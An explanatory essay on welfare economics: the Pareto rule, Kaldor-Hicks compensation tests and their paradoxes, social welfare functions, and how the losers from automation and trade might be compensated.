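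A more serious difficulty is that "utility" is used in two senses. In the 2001 paper, the rejected changes leave everyone better off, while in the 2004 reply, everyone prefers them. If utility means preference, a council that refuses to let the neighbours use asbestos panels violates the Pareto principle, but few people would think less of the council for refusing. On that reading, the theorem shows that anyone who weighs other considerations will sometimes go against a unanimous preference, but the examples of the duel, the balconies and the panels have already given good reasons to do so.

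If utility measures wellbeing, banning the panels doesn't violate the Pareto rule, because the panels are bad for everyone. The same reasoning applies to some of the views that Kaplow and Shavell meant their theorem to count against, including Sen's proposal to judge a society by people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. If capabilities are a better guide than preferences to how well a life goes, a council that uses them still cares only about wellbeing.

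The council that honours the promise is harder to excuse, because it makes all three neighbours worse off for the sake of someone dead. But we can't tell from the theorem how much worse off they are. With ten extra points for the promise, the council never asks the neighbours to give up more than £10 each. People who think promises to the dead matter presumably think keeping them is worth some loss, and they may not find £10 absurd.

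### Who gets a veto

How often a change passes the filter depends on whether the filter tests preferences or wellbeing. Suppose a town of 1,000 people considers letting its library stock the disputed novel, and each resident independently has a 1 per cent chance of disapproving. Somebody will almost certainly object, and under the preference test one objection is enough to block the book. Under the wellbeing test, if disapproval alone does not make a life go worse, only residents whom the book makes worse off in some other way can block it. Calabresi counted such disapproval as a loss and found no improvements available, while the study of the 1979 tax credit ignored it and found one.

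The wellbeing version can also block changes that people want but that are bad for them, such as cheaper cigarettes or, for users who like a flattering chatbot, more flattery. Unless it makes an exception for generosity, it even blocks sacrifices that parents would gladly make for their children.

Judging whether a change is better for everyone requires an account of what makes a life go well. Philosophers have proposed pleasant experience, the satisfaction of the desires a person would have if fully informed, and a list of goods such as health, knowledge and friendship. These accounts can give different answers even in ordinary cases. If the prude hates every page of the novel but comes away understanding other people better, reading it was probably bad for him if only pleasant experience matters, but may have been good for him according to the list. An official who relied on the list could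 justify making him read the novel for his own good.

The wellbeing version removes much of what made unanimity attractive to people who distrust officials. Under the preference version, anyone can stop a change by refusing it, and Buchanan valued consent because he thought nothing else could show that a change was an improvement. Under the wellbeing version, an official can tell Cleo that the playground would be good for her and build it over her objection. The official must claim to understand Cleo's wellbeing better than she does, but doesn't have to compare it with Ben's.

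A group could require both that everyone agree to a change and that it make nobody's life worse. That would stop both the asbestos panels and the paternalistic official. But fewer changes would pass than under either test alone, and the landlord could still block the charity.

### When the choice decides who will exist

Both versions refer to "everyone", but many policies affect who will be born. A new railway changes where people live and whom they meet, and so which children they have. It isn't obvious how to count a person who exists under only one option.

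The seemingly reasonable rule of considering only people who exist in both options can rank options in a circle. The philosopher Larry Temkin showed this in 1987 with an example that Sakamoto (2024) uses as a starting point in *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles*. Three possible people each exist in two of three possible worlds, u, v and w. One has a wellbeing of 2 in u and 1 in v, another has 2 in v and 1 in w, and the last has 2 in w and 1 in u. Each pair of worlds has only one person in common, and ranking each pair by that person's wellbeing puts u above v, v above w, and w above u.

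In Temkin's case a single person decides each comparison, which falls well short of unanimity. Sakamoto shows that the trouble remains even if all but one of the possible people must strictly gain, and the last one either doesn't mind or is missing from at least one of the options being compared. Three possible people and six options are enough to produce it.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
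|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 2 | does not exist |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| D | 2 | does not exist | 4 |
| E | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| F | does not exist | 4 | 2 |

Two people do better in A than in B, and the third is missing from B, so A ranks above B. In the same way, B ranks above C, C above D, D above E, and E above F. But persons 2 and 3 do better in F than in A, so F ranks above A, which makes the ranking circular. The same construction works for any larger number of possible people. With a thousand, 999 would gain at each step and the ranking would still be circular.

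Treating a missing person as neutral causes trouble too. Suppose everyone has the same good life. We remove one person, bring them back with a slightly better life, and then do the same for everyone else in turn. If the situations before and after each step rank equally because nobody else is affected, then the start and the end must also rank equally, even though everyone is better off at the end.

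In *Parity and Pareto*, Hedden traces these cycles to a small change in wording. The usual principle requires that a change be at least as good for everyone else, but many writers require only that it be "not worse". The two phrases mean the same thing as long as every pair of options is comparable for each person. But if one option is neither better nor worse for someone than another, nor equally good, more changes count as improvements under the looser wording, and this leads to cycles. Existing and never existing may be such a pair. Sakamoto shows that two careers can be another, when someone cannot say whether life as a scholar would be better or worse than life as an artist.

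Under the stricter wording, two options can't be compared if a possible person is missing from one of them, so people who never exist can block a change just as Cleo can. To avoid this, a planner could assign a value to not existing. Sakamoto objects that if the value is low, a vast population with lives slightly above it can rank higher than a smaller one whose members all flourish, and that if it is high, a large population with good lives slightly below it ranks lower than one person living alone exactly at that level. The planner could use each person's own view of whether existing is worthwhile instead of one value for all, but nobody can ask people who have not been born.

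A group can also settle in advance who counts as "everyone", for example the people alive today. The circles then disappear, because the list is the same for every pair of options. But suppose a town can pump its aquifer dry over the next 120 years. The cheap water benefits everyone now alive, and it gradually changes who meets whom, so by the time the wells fail, everyone in town is someone who would never have been born if the town had saved the water. They are poor, but glad to be alive. If only present people count, pumping is a Pareto improvement on saving the water. If future people count too, the two policies have different populations and neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, so a town already pumping will carry on.

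## Can hypothetical compensation fill the silence?

The Pareto rule cannot rank two policies when each suits different people. In the 1930s economists began to see how much of their advice this ruled out. Their standard example was the 1846 repeal of Britain's Corn Laws, which had taxed imported grain and so kept bread expensive and landowners' rents high. Repeal made bread cheaper but hurt landowners, so it was not a Pareto improvement.

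Roy Harrod put the problem to Robbins in 1938. He argued that if economists may not compare the landowners' losses with the gains of people who bought bread, they can't recommend repealing the Corn Laws, or almost anything else. HET Website's *The Paretian System* quotes his conclusion that, in that case, "the economist as an advisor is completely stultified". Decades later Robbins answered that he would defend repeal because it enlarged people's liberty of choice.

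Nicholas Kaldor proposed a different solution in 1939. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, he thought an economist need only show that the rest of the community would still be better off after fully compensating everyone who lost. He considered it a political question whether the landowners should actually receive the money.

John Hicks took up the idea a few months later in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (1939). He warned that refusing to judge policies could become an excuse for avoiding live issues and lead to the "euthanasia of our science". He compared judging an economy by many people's preferences to taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. Anyone averaging the readings would have to decide how much weight to give each one, and equal weights are only one option. Kaldor's test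 seemed to make that decision unnecessary.

Hicks also explained why strict Pareto improvements are rare in a market economy. Almost any reform changes some price, which helps buyers at the expense of sellers or the other way round. He therefore counted a reform as "permitted" if it would still produce a net gain after compensation, whether or not anybody actually paid the compensation.

The idea is most convincing when a reform yields more of everything. In an example from *Welfare Economics*, a country has 50 bottles of wine and 40 bolts of cloth before it opens its borders to trade, and 60 bottles and 50 bolts afterward. The government could give everyone what they had before and still have ten of each to hand out. If it doesn't, the skilled cloth-makers who now have to pick grapes will be poorer. Economists still defend free trade this way. Glick and Lozada cite a 2012 survey of prominent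 academic economists in which nobody disagreed that free trade's long-run gains exceed any losses.

### Three tests

Let u(x) be the list of everyone's utilities in state x. Let U(x) be the set of lists that the government could produce by redistributing the goods available in x. Lists can dominate one another just as options can.

| Test | A move from x to y passes if | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kaldor | some list in U(y) dominates u(x) | the winners could pay the losers and still gain |
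| Hicks | no list in U(x) dominates u(y) | the losers could not gain by paying the winners to keep x |
| Scitovsky's double test | both conditions hold | the winners could pay for the change, and the losers could not pay to stop it |

The names are slightly misleading. The HET Website credits Hicks with the version in which the losers offer a bribe, but Hicks worded the test in his 1939 paper much as Kaldor did. Tibor Scitovsky proposed the double test in 1941, after finding that the Kaldor test could give contradictory results.

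### Pears or apples

Suppose Ada and Ben have enough water for a pear orchard or an apple orchard, but not both. Ada owns most of the pear trees and Ben owns most of the apple trees, but each prefers the other's fruit. Ada gets 1 unit of utility from a kilogram of pears and 2 from a kilogram of apples. Ben gets 2 from a kilogram of pears and 1 from a kilogram of apples.

In state X, Ada and Ben water the pears and harvest 7.5 kg. Ada has 6 kg and Ben has 1.5 kg, so their utilities are (6,3). If Ada gave Ben 2 kg, their utilities would be (4,7).

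In state Y they water the apples and again harvest 7.5 kg. Ada has 1.5 kg and Ben has 6 kg, so their utilities are (3,6). If Ben gave Ada 2 kg, their utilities would be (7,4).

The move from X to Y passes the Kaldor test, because (7,4) dominates (6,3). But the move from Y back to X passes too, because (4,7) dominates (3,6). An economist who used this test would advise Ada and Ben to switch to apples and then immediately back to pears, the kind of result Scitovsky called "absurd".

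Both moves fail the Hicks test. Before the switch to apples, Ada could offer Ben 2 kg of pears to cancel it, which would leave them at (4,7) instead of (3,6). Before the switch back, Ben could make Ada a similar offer in apples. Neither move therefore passes the double test, and X and Y remain unranked, as they do under the Pareto rule.

The contradiction arises because the better orchard depends on who gets the fruit. If Ben gets most of it, pears are better for both of them, and if Ada gets most of it, apples are. If they divide either harvest so that each has a utility of 5, it makes no difference which trees they water. Kaldor had hoped that economists could measure how much a society produces and leave its division to politicians. That works for the country with more wine and more cloth, but here nobody can say which harvest is larger without first deciding how to divide it.

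### Going round in a circle

The double test avoids a direct contradiction between two states, but it can still fail when there are more than two. Suppose Ada and Ben can also choose two slightly smaller harvests, which they would share equally.

| State | Harvest | Ada has | Ben has | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 7.5 kg of pears | 6 kg | 1.5 kg | (6,3) |
| V | 7 kg of apples | 3.5 kg | 3.5 kg | (7,3.5) |
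| Y | 7.5 kg of apples | 1.5 kg | 6 kg | (3,6) |
| Z | 7 kg of pears | 3.5 kg | 3.5 kg | (3.5,7) |

Both of them are better off in V than in X, and no division of X's pears would be as good for both as V, so V beats X on the double test.

Going from V to Y hurts Ada, but it also passes. Y has more apples, so Ben could compensate her and still gain. No division of V's 7 kg could make both of them as well off as they are in Y, because that would take 7.5 kg.

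So Y beats V and V beats X, but Y does not beat X. Gorman (1955) proved in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* that the double test is not transitive. In HET Website's illustration of his result, as in the orchard, the test does not rank the first and last options in the chain against each other.

Continuing the chain produces a cycle, which is worse than a gap. Ada and Ben both gain by going from Y to Z, and the move from Z to X passes the double test for the same reason as the move from V to Y. They could therefore make four approved changes and end up back at X.

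Paul Samuelson proposed a stricter test in 1950. A state passes only if it allows every division of utility that was possible before, and better ones too. The test compares U(x) with U(y) and ignores how people actually divide the goods. It is transitive, but it usually can't rank states that offer more of one good and less of another. It also conflicts with the Pareto rule. Samuelson's test puts Y above V and X above Z, because in each pair the first has more of the same fruit. The Pareto rule puts V above X and Z above Y, so accepting both produces the same cycle.

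### Adding up money

In practice, economists usually estimate what a change is worth to each person in money and add up the amounts, rather than work out every possible redistribution. The usual measure is the compensating variation, which is the most money a person could give up after the change and still be as well off as before. It is negative for someone who would need to receive money.

This shortcut has a reversal of its own. Suppose a change redistributes a fixed stock of goods, so that person i has bundle xᵢ before and yᵢ after, and let p be the prices after the change. Person i could return to the old level of satisfaction by buying xᵢ again, at a cost of p·xᵢ, or might manage it more cheaply by buying more of whatever now costs less. The compensating variation is therefore at least p·yᵢ − p·xᵢ. Adding up over everyone gives:

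Σ CVᵢ ≥ p·Σyᵢ − p·Σxᵢ = 0

The right-hand side is zero because the total stock has not changed. The sum on the left is positive if anyone can save money by switching between goods. But the same argument applies to the change back, using the old prices, so the calculation can show a gain in both directions. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law credits Robin Boadway with discovering this in 1974, and adds that such contradictions are usual when relative prices change. They don't arise if relative prices stay the same, or if people have identical tastes and spend the same proportions of their income on each good whether they are rich or poor.

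A new footbridge in one village probably satisfies the condition about prices well enough, but a large tariff reform doesn't, and Kaldor wanted the test for policies of that kind. Platts (1978), in *The Use of the Measures of Economic Surplus in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, observed that analysts paid attention to Scitovsky's problem in theory but seldom in practice.

Measuring preferences in money also gives those of rich people more influence. Suppose lorries must use one of two streets, each with ten households, and everybody dislikes the noise equally. Each household on the rich street would pay £500 to get rid of the lorries. Each household on the poor street would put up with them for £200. Moving the lorries from the rich street to the poor one passes the Kaldor test, with a surplus of £3,000. If the lorries already use the poor street, its residents can't afford to pay the rich households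 enough to take them back.

Lozada (2024), in *A Neoclassical Theory of Use Value and its application to Social Decision-Making*, prefers "willingness and ability to pay" to the usual "willingness to pay" for this reason. He writes that people live in Cancer Alley, a polluted part of Louisiana, because they lack wealth, and that the usual phrase might suggest they don't mind pollution. Measuring gains in goods instead of money doesn't solve the problem either. He constructs an economy in which applying the Kaldor test twice justifies taking everything from one person, and applying the Hicks test twice justifies taking almost everything from the other.

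This objection is much weaker if the winners actually pay. A poor household that freely accepts £300 for the noise is better off by its own ranking, though we might still object to the poverty that makes £300 so attractive. If nobody pays, the household gets the noise and no money, and the £200 in the calculation only makes its loss look small.

### Losers who get nothing

Hicks knew that reformers seldom compensated the people they harmed. He wrote that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He still did not think losers should always receive compensation, because some might not deserve it and others might have taken a risk they should have allowed for. But he urged economists to consider each reform together with a way of compensating the losers, and to count any damage the compensation itself did to production. He expected this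 to rule out many reforms with small gains.

The economist Ian Little made the ethical objection in 1950. Suppose a change makes the poor poorer and the rich so much richer that they could more than compensate the poor, but they don't, so the poor remain worse off. Little doubted that many people in England would say that such a change must increase the community's wealth.

Kaldor's defenders could answer that passing the test shows only that the new policy, combined with suitable transfers, would be better for everyone than the status quo. This is useful to know if the government can make the transfers without lump-sum taxes, which no real government has. But it supports adopting the policy only together with the transfers, since without them the landowners could accept everything the economist had shown and still object to losing their rents.

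### Do gains and losses even out?

In 1941 Hicks suggested a defence of the compensation test that does not require compensation for each reform. If a society consistently adopts changes that pass the test, people who lose from one change may gain from other changes and be better off overall. Little replied that nothing guarantees this.

Suppose each project has the same payoffs as the neighbours' thirty proposals, a gain of £30 each for two thirds of the population and a loss of £20 each for the rest, and chance decides who loses each time. After thirty projects, only about 740 people in a million will have lost overall.

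The result depends heavily on the size of the net gain. If half the population gains £21 from each project and the other half loses £20, about 43 per cent of people have lost overall after thirty projects. Reducing that share to 2.5 per cent would take about 6,500 projects.

It also depends on losses falling on different people. If one group in the original example wins only one project in three, its members lose an average of £100 each after thirty projects and £1,000 after three hundred, so a longer series makes them worse off. This could happen in the lorry example if analysts measure gains by what people would pay, because the projects that pass will then tend to favour the same rich streets and the losers will not be a random sample.

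Finally, people must survive their losses long enough to benefit from later gains. A family that loses its farm in the first project may have left the district before the others are built.

Zerbe and Scott propose dropping the appeal to potential compensation and judging a whole portfolio of projects instead. This form of the argument is more honest, because if a portfolio leaves almost everyone better off, it comes close to an actual Pareto improvement, and hypothetical payments add nothing to the case for it. But analysts then have to check how the portfolio affects different groups, which a project-by-project test lets them ignore.

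### Choosing the weights openly

In *The Kaldor compensation test and rational choice*, Bossert (1996) asks when the test gives consistent answers. He finds that its consistency is closely connected to whether a society's choices about distribution could all come from a single ranking of people's utilities.

In the orchard, no consistent ranking could explain where Ada and Ben end up. When they have pears, they end up at (6,3) although (4,7) is possible, so the ranking would have to put (6,3) above (4,7). It would also have to put (4,7) above (3,6), which is worse for both. When they have apples, they end up at (3,6) although (7,4) is possible, so it would have to put (3,6) above (7,4). But (7,4) is better for both than (6,3), so it would have to rank above (6,3), making the ranking circular.

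Now suppose a single ranking that respects dominance determines how Ada and Ben divide every harvest. If some division of y's goods dominates the actual outcome in x, the actual outcome in y must also rank above the outcome in x, since it is the best that y allows. So the reverse move can't also pass the Kaldor test. But anyone who has such a ranking can use it to compare x and y directly. Bossert concludes that where the test is consistent, society could have used a social welfare ordering in the first place.

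Economists at Harvard had already suggested doing that. Bergson (1938), in *A reformulation of certain aspects of welfare economics*, introduced what economists now call the Bergson-Samuelson social welfare function, which has the general form:

W = W(U₁, U₂, …, Uₙ)

The function turns the utilities of n people into one number for society. It normally respects the Pareto principle. Beyond that, its shape reflects a view about how much one person's gain matters compared with another's loss. A utilitarian adds up the utilities, while a follower of the philosopher John Rawls considers only the lowest one. The table applies three such functions to the four harvests.

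| State | Utilities | Sum | Lowest | Sum, counting Ada twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (6,3) | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| V | (7,3.5) | 10.5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Y | (3,6) | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Z | (3.5,7) | 10.5 | 3.5 | 14 |

None of these functions can lead Ada and Ben in a circle, because each function gives every state a single number. All three put V above X and Z above Y, as the Pareto rule does. Each must therefore reject at least one of the other two moves that passed the double test. The plain sum and the lowest utility reject both. The sum that counts Ada twice rejects the move from V to Y, which greatly lowers her utility, and approves the move from Z to X, which raises it.

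This consistency requires numbers that can be compared between people. Multiplying all of Ada's numbers by ten would leave her ranking unchanged, but the sum would then put X far above Y. Choosing both scales and the function together means deciding how to compare Ada and Ben. Bergson and Samuelson accepted that this was a value judgement but thought economists could study its consequences. Their approach doesn't specify which function to choose or who should choose it.

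### Agreeing on a range

Most people who are unsure exactly how Ada's gains compare with Ben's would still reject some comparisons as absurd. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) noted that earlier writers had considered only the cases where people's welfare is fully comparable or not comparable at all. He developed the cases in between.

The method begins with a set of permitted weights. State x ranks at least as high as state y if the weighted gains cover the weighted losses for every permitted choice of weights a₁, …, aₙ:

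Σ aᵢ·[uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y)] ≥ 0

This requires more information than the Pareto rule uses, because the size of each person's gains and losses now matters as well as their direction. Suppose the orchard numbers do measure those sizes, and that one of Ben's units is worth r of Ada's.

If r could be any positive number, we could rank two options only when one dominated the other. In any other pair, one person gains and the other loses, and which change outweighs the other would depend on r. Narrowing the range of r lets us rank more pairs. Going from Y to V, Ada gains 4 units and Ben loses 2.5, so V is better as long as r is below 1.6. Going from X to Z, Ada loses 2.5 units and Ben gains 4, so Z is better as long as r is above 0.625. The other two pairs, X with Y and V with Z, depend on whether r is above or below 1.

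| Permitted values of r | Pairs settled, out of six | Result |
|---|---|---|
| any positive number | 2 | V above X, Z above Y |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 3 | also V above Y |
| 0.7 to 1.5 | 4 | also Z above X |
| 1.1 to 1.5 | 6 | Z, then V, then Y, then X |

In the last row the ranking is complete even though nobody has settled on an exact value of r. The ranking is also transitive in every row, because each value of r gives a transitive order. If all of these orders rank one state above a second and the second above a third, they all rank the first above the third.

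People who disagree about r can use the method to find what they agree on. If one official thinks r is 0.7 and another thinks it is 1.5, both will accept the four pairs in the third row. They don't need to check the values in between, because the balance of gains and losses changes at a steady rate as r rises. Someone may not know how to compare Nero's pleasure in the fire with the loss of a Roman's home, but feel sure that the pleasure does not outweigh the loss of a thousand homes. If the fire would destroy ten thousand equally valued homes, they can rank saving Rome above letting it burn.

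Evidence may help narrow a range. Little argued that comparisons of satisfaction are judgements about facts, and that we can safely say a dollar means more to a poor man than to a rich one. In 1944 the economist Abba Lerner went further, arguing that since nobody knows who has the greater capacity for satisfaction, we should treat everyone's capacity as equal. That replaces the range with a single value, whereas Sen's method keeps the uncertainty and leaves some pairs unranked.

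Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, lets the weights vary with the pair of options. The more strongly a person feels about a choice, relative to some norm, the more influence they have over it. This would suit a neighbour who cares only about the playground, but somebody still has to choose the norm.

Small changes in the range can matter. Had the officials allowed r to be as low as 0.6, they would no longer have agreed that Z is better than X. They also can't avoid creating losers, since moving from X to Z leaves Ada with 3.5 units instead of 6. Their method at least counts that loss in full, whereas the Kaldor test offsets it with hypothetical compensation from Ben. But Ada has an obvious reason to insist on a range that includes very low values of r, and Ben has the same reason to insist on very high ones. If everyone affected can veto the choice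 of range, it will end up including every positive value of r, which brings back the Pareto rule.

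## Can the losers from a new technology actually be paid?

A change can pass the compensation tests even if the losers receive nothing. Under the Pareto filter, the winners must pay every loser enough to leave them no worse off. Economists have studied this problem closely for new technologies, which can make a country richer while ruining people who did nothing wrong.

Korinek (2019), in *Labor in the Age of Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, separates two effects of a new technology. The technology lets an economy produce more from the same resources, and it changes prices, which moves income from some people to others. Suppose software can read X-rays. Patients get more and better scans. Radiologists earn less because hospitals need them less, while nurses and the specialists who rely on scans may earn more. The price changes alone create no overall loss, because somebody else gains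 whatever a radiologist loses in wages. The extra output adds to the total, so the winners gain more than the losers lose.

Whether that surplus can reach the losers depends on the circumstances. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) sort these into four main cases in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*.

Ideally, everyone could buy insurance against inventions before knowing whether they would be a worker or an inventor. Radiologists would collect a payout when the software arrived, and progress would benefit everyone. Nobody sells such insurance, because people can't write a contract about an invention that no one has imagined, and once they can imagine it, the premium is already high. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore see compensation as a replacement for a missing market rather than interference with a working one.

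If people can't insure themselves against losses from a new technology but the government can move money at no cost, everyone can still gain, though they might not. Korinek and Stiglitz call it rational for workers to resist a machine that makes them poorer if nobody compensates them.

If moving money is costly, the winners may not gain enough to compensate the losers in full, even when total gains exceed total losses. Suppose a machine brings its owners £10 million and costs workers £6 million. If the owners lose £2 for every £1 that reaches the workers, full compensation would cost them £12 million, which is more than they gained.

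In the last case, markets work so badly that an invention leaves less to share overall, so even costless transfers cannot make everyone better off. Korinek and Stiglitz cite one reading of the Great Depression as an example, in which better farming methods lowered food prices and farm incomes. Many farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities, and they bought fewer manufactured goods, so city workers suffered too.

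Korinek and Stiglitz mostly compare broad groups, such as workers and entrepreneurs. They concede that strict Pareto improvements are very hard to find if every individual counts, because a better product usually hurts somebody selling a worse one.

Whether the Pareto rule allows compensation also depends on the baseline. An inventor doesn't normally need the radiologists' consent to sell the software. Once hospitals are using it, a tax to compensate radiologists makes the winners worse off than they are now, so they can veto it. The rule allows compensation only if it is adopted together with the technology, or if the baseline is the world before the technology arrived.

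### Taxing a windfall

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest avoiding the cost of redistribution by taxing things whose supply people cannot reduce. Suppose a valley has a fixed amount of land and 100 workers, who earn £20,000 each. Then 300 machines arrive, each able to do one worker's job. If output is proportional to the square root of total labour, human and mechanical, it doubles, with half still going to labour and half to land.

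| Yearly income | Before | After | After a £1 million tax on land |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers | £2 million | £1 million | £2 million |
| 300 machines | none | £3 million | £3 million |
| Landowners | £2 million | £4 million | £3 million |

Competition from the machines halves the workers' pay, but it doubles the rent on land, which is now the scarce resource. The tax restores the workers' income and leaves the landowners £1 million better off than before. It doesn't reduce output, because the landowners cannot respond by reducing the supply of land.

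The landowners' gain is always large enough in a model of this kind. Suppose H workers and M machines are perfect substitutes, and the machines lower the wage from w₀ to w₁. The last machine adds w₁ to output and the earlier ones add more, so output rises by at least w₁M. Payments to labour change by w₁(H + M) − w₀H. Landowners receive the rest:

landowners' gain ≥ w₁M − [w₁(H + M) − w₀H] = H(w₀ − w₁)

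The right-hand side is the workers' loss. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that the gain and the loss are equal for one small additional machine.

The argument is harder to apply to buildings and equipment, because people can respond to a tax by supplying less of them. A tax on existing equipment takes a windfall, but a tax on new equipment discourages investment, so the government has to distinguish existing equipment from new. Korinek and Stiglitz think very large fortunes leave more room for taxation. They doubt that Bill Gates would have worked any less if he had known the government would take half his returns above $10 billion.

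Even taxing land has problems. Someone who bought a field after the machines were announced paid a price that already reflected the higher rents, so the buyer would pay the tax although the previous owner got the windfall. The workers may also need more than their old wages, because competition for land can raise their housing costs.

### What the government cannot see

A government could in principle tax nurses to compensate the radiologists. But it would have to work out how much of each nurse's pay rise came from the software, which Korinek considers impractical. Many people would also think it unfair to tax nurses to compensate better-paid radiologists. Korinek instead proposes progressive taxes and a safety net, which would limit the worst losses but leave many radiologists poorer than before.

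*Pigou Creates Losers* shows how this lack of information can prevent a government from compensating every loser, even when a policy has a clear overall benefit. It derives a condition linking the size of the benefit to how well a government can predict each person's loss, and finds that a petrol tax to reduce carbon emissions does not meet it. Suppose the tax costs households £300 on average and the government can return £350 to each. A household that drives a lot and loses £500 is still £150 short. If the government cannot distinguish this household from a similar one that drives little, it would have to pay both £500 to cover the loss.

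The cost of losing a job varies even more. According to The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme in Washington, people who lose a job they have held for many years typically earn 15 to 25 per cent less every year for the rest of their working lives, about $220,000 in total. They lose less if they find similar work and much more if they have to change industry or occupation. A government that pays the average in advance will therefore underpay many. If it waits and makes up the whole difference, a printer who used to earn £40,000 has no financial reason to take a job at £35,000 instead of one at £25,000.

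### Keeping everyone's prices the same

Dixit and Norman, in *The Gains From Free Trade*, showed how a government can compensate losers without identifying them. They wrote about opening a country to trade, but the method also applies to technology. The government taxes or subsidises every good and every kind of work so that households face the same prices and wages as before. Everyone then buys the same things, works the same hours and is exactly as well off. Businesses face the new prices, so they still adopt the better methods.

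Suppose weavers earn £10 an hour and take 100 hours to weave 100 metres of cloth, which sells for £10 a metre. A new loom, whose cost we ignore, halves the time. The weavers spend the other 50 hours baking, and each produces £6 worth of bread an hour. The market wage for weavers falls to £6 an hour, and the price of cloth falls to £3 a metre.

The government taxes cloth at £7 a metre, which raises £700, and adds £4 an hour to weavers' wages, which costs £400. Cloth still costs £10 in the shops and weavers still earn £10 an hour. The government has £300 left, which is the value of the extra bread. It can use this money to lower the tax on something everyone buys, so everyone gains.

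The government doesn't need lump-sum transfers or have to find out who lost. But it needs a separate tax rate for each kind of work that the technology affects differently. It also has to stop people from passing off one kind of work as another, so that a baker, for example, can't collect the weavers' subsidy.

The scheme also leaves weavers with no reason to become bakers, because they earn £10 an hour either way. If changing jobs costs them anything, they will stay weavers, and the extra bread won't be baked. Feenstra and Lewis, in *Trade Adjustment Assistance and Pareto Gains From Trade*, add a payment for moving to another industry. The government offers everyone the same payment, so it doesn't need to know what the move costs each person. If it knows how those costs vary across the population, it can choose an amount that its budget will cover. Under the conditions they identify, the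 scheme and the payment together can leave nobody worse off.

### Compensating for the compensation

Most governments rely on an income tax, which treats a weaver and a baker with the same income alike. Schulz, Tsyvinski and Werquin (2023), in *Generalized compensation principle*, ask how a government could change that tax to make everyone as well off as they were before a shock to wages.

Compensating the losers is simple if the tax reform itself doesn't affect wages. If a small shock lowers somebody's after-tax income by $300, the government cuts their tax bill by $300. The reform may also change the tax rate on their next dollar of earnings, but this barely affects how well off they are. As with the 1975 tax credit, people who have already chosen the hours that suit them best gain almost nothing by adjusting those hours slightly.

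If wages respond to how much people work, a tax cut that encourages many cleaners to work longer hours lowers cleaners' hourly pay and raises the pay of people whose work complements theirs. The government must compensate for these changes too, so it has to adjust tax rates again, which changes hours and wages again. Schulz and colleagues solve for the reform that accounts for all these repeated adjustments.

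For a shock that lowers the wages of everyone earning more than y\* by the same small percentage, and with a standard production function, their formula is:

T̂(y)/y = (1 − T′(y))·[ŵ(y) − (y/y\*)ᵏ + C]

T̂(y) is the change in the tax bill at income y, scaled to the size of the shock, and T′(y) is the existing marginal rate. The term ŵ(y) is −1 above y\* and 0 below it, so it cancels the direct loss. The next term applies only below y\*. It cuts the taxes of people the shock did not hit, because a tax cut that began abruptly at y\* would distort how much people near that income work. The exponent k is the elasticity of labour demand divided by that of labour supply. If k is 3, this correction is an eighth as large, as a share of income, for someone who earns half of y\* as for someone who earns just under y\*. The constant C raises everyone's average tax rate to offset the gains that people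 receive when others work more.

Schulz and colleagues call a shock "compensable" if the government can make all these changes without losing money. They apply this test to industrial robots in the United States, using Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimates of how one more robot per thousand workers, roughly the increase between 1990 and 2007, affects wages.

| | Worker at the 10th percentile | Worker at the 85th percentile |
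|---|---|---|
| Effect of robots on the wage | down 0.76 per cent | up 0.06 per cent |
| Tax change if the reform doesn't affect wages | cut of $73 a year | increase of $33 a year |
| Tax change if it does | cut of $70 a year | cut of $58 a year |

The worker at the 85th percentile gained from the robots but still gets a tax cut, because the reform lowers that worker's wage by more than the robots raised it. With so many people receiving cuts, the government runs a deficit of $145 per person, so robots fail the test. Only $47 of that deficit comes from the robots' effect on tax revenue before any compensation.

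The result shows only that an income tax on workers could not pay for the compensation. The winners from robots may still have gained enough to pay it. The model's firms earn no profits, so the model has no robot owners to tax, and the wage estimates come from comparing local areas, which would miss any benefit that cheaper goods brought to the whole country.

The formula is also designed for small shocks. In simulations of a fall in middle-class wages, the reform offset at least 95 per cent of the harm from a 1 per cent fall, at least 78 per cent from a 5 per cent fall, and at least about 53 per cent from a 10 per cent fall.

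### What the United States tried

The best-known attempt to pay losers is Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for workers displaced by imports. *Costs and Benefits of Trade Adjustment Assistance* (Aho and Bayard, 1984) traces it to a 1954 proposal by the head of the steelworkers' union. Congress created the programme in 1962 to win union support for an international round of tariff cuts, so it was at least partly a payment for consent.

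The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes a programme for people who lost their jobs involuntarily because of foreign competition. The programme paid for training and help finding work, and supported people's incomes while they trained. Before 2009, those in full-time training could receive cash for up to two years. From 2002, some workers aged 50 and over could also get wage insurance.

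Workers had to petition for help, and a government investigator decided whether imports had caused their job losses. Workers who lost jobs to machines did not qualify, even if their losses were just as large. Those who kept their jobs at lower pay generally got no help either. Shoppers who bought the cheaper imports did not pay directly for the help.

The evidence on earnings is mixed. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance*, which argues for ending the programme, reports that a 2012 evaluation and three earlier ones found that it did not improve participants' employment outcomes. Comparing participants with non-participants is difficult because people who enrol may have worse prospects than those who find a job without help.

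Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, reduces this problem by exploiting differences in how often investigators approved petitions. Cases went to investigators almost at random, so similar workers had different chances of getting help. Hyman found that approval raised earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years, though the yearly advantage had faded by the end. The benefit is substantial, but it is less than a quarter of the Hamilton Project's figure for the lifetime loss of a typical long-serving worker.

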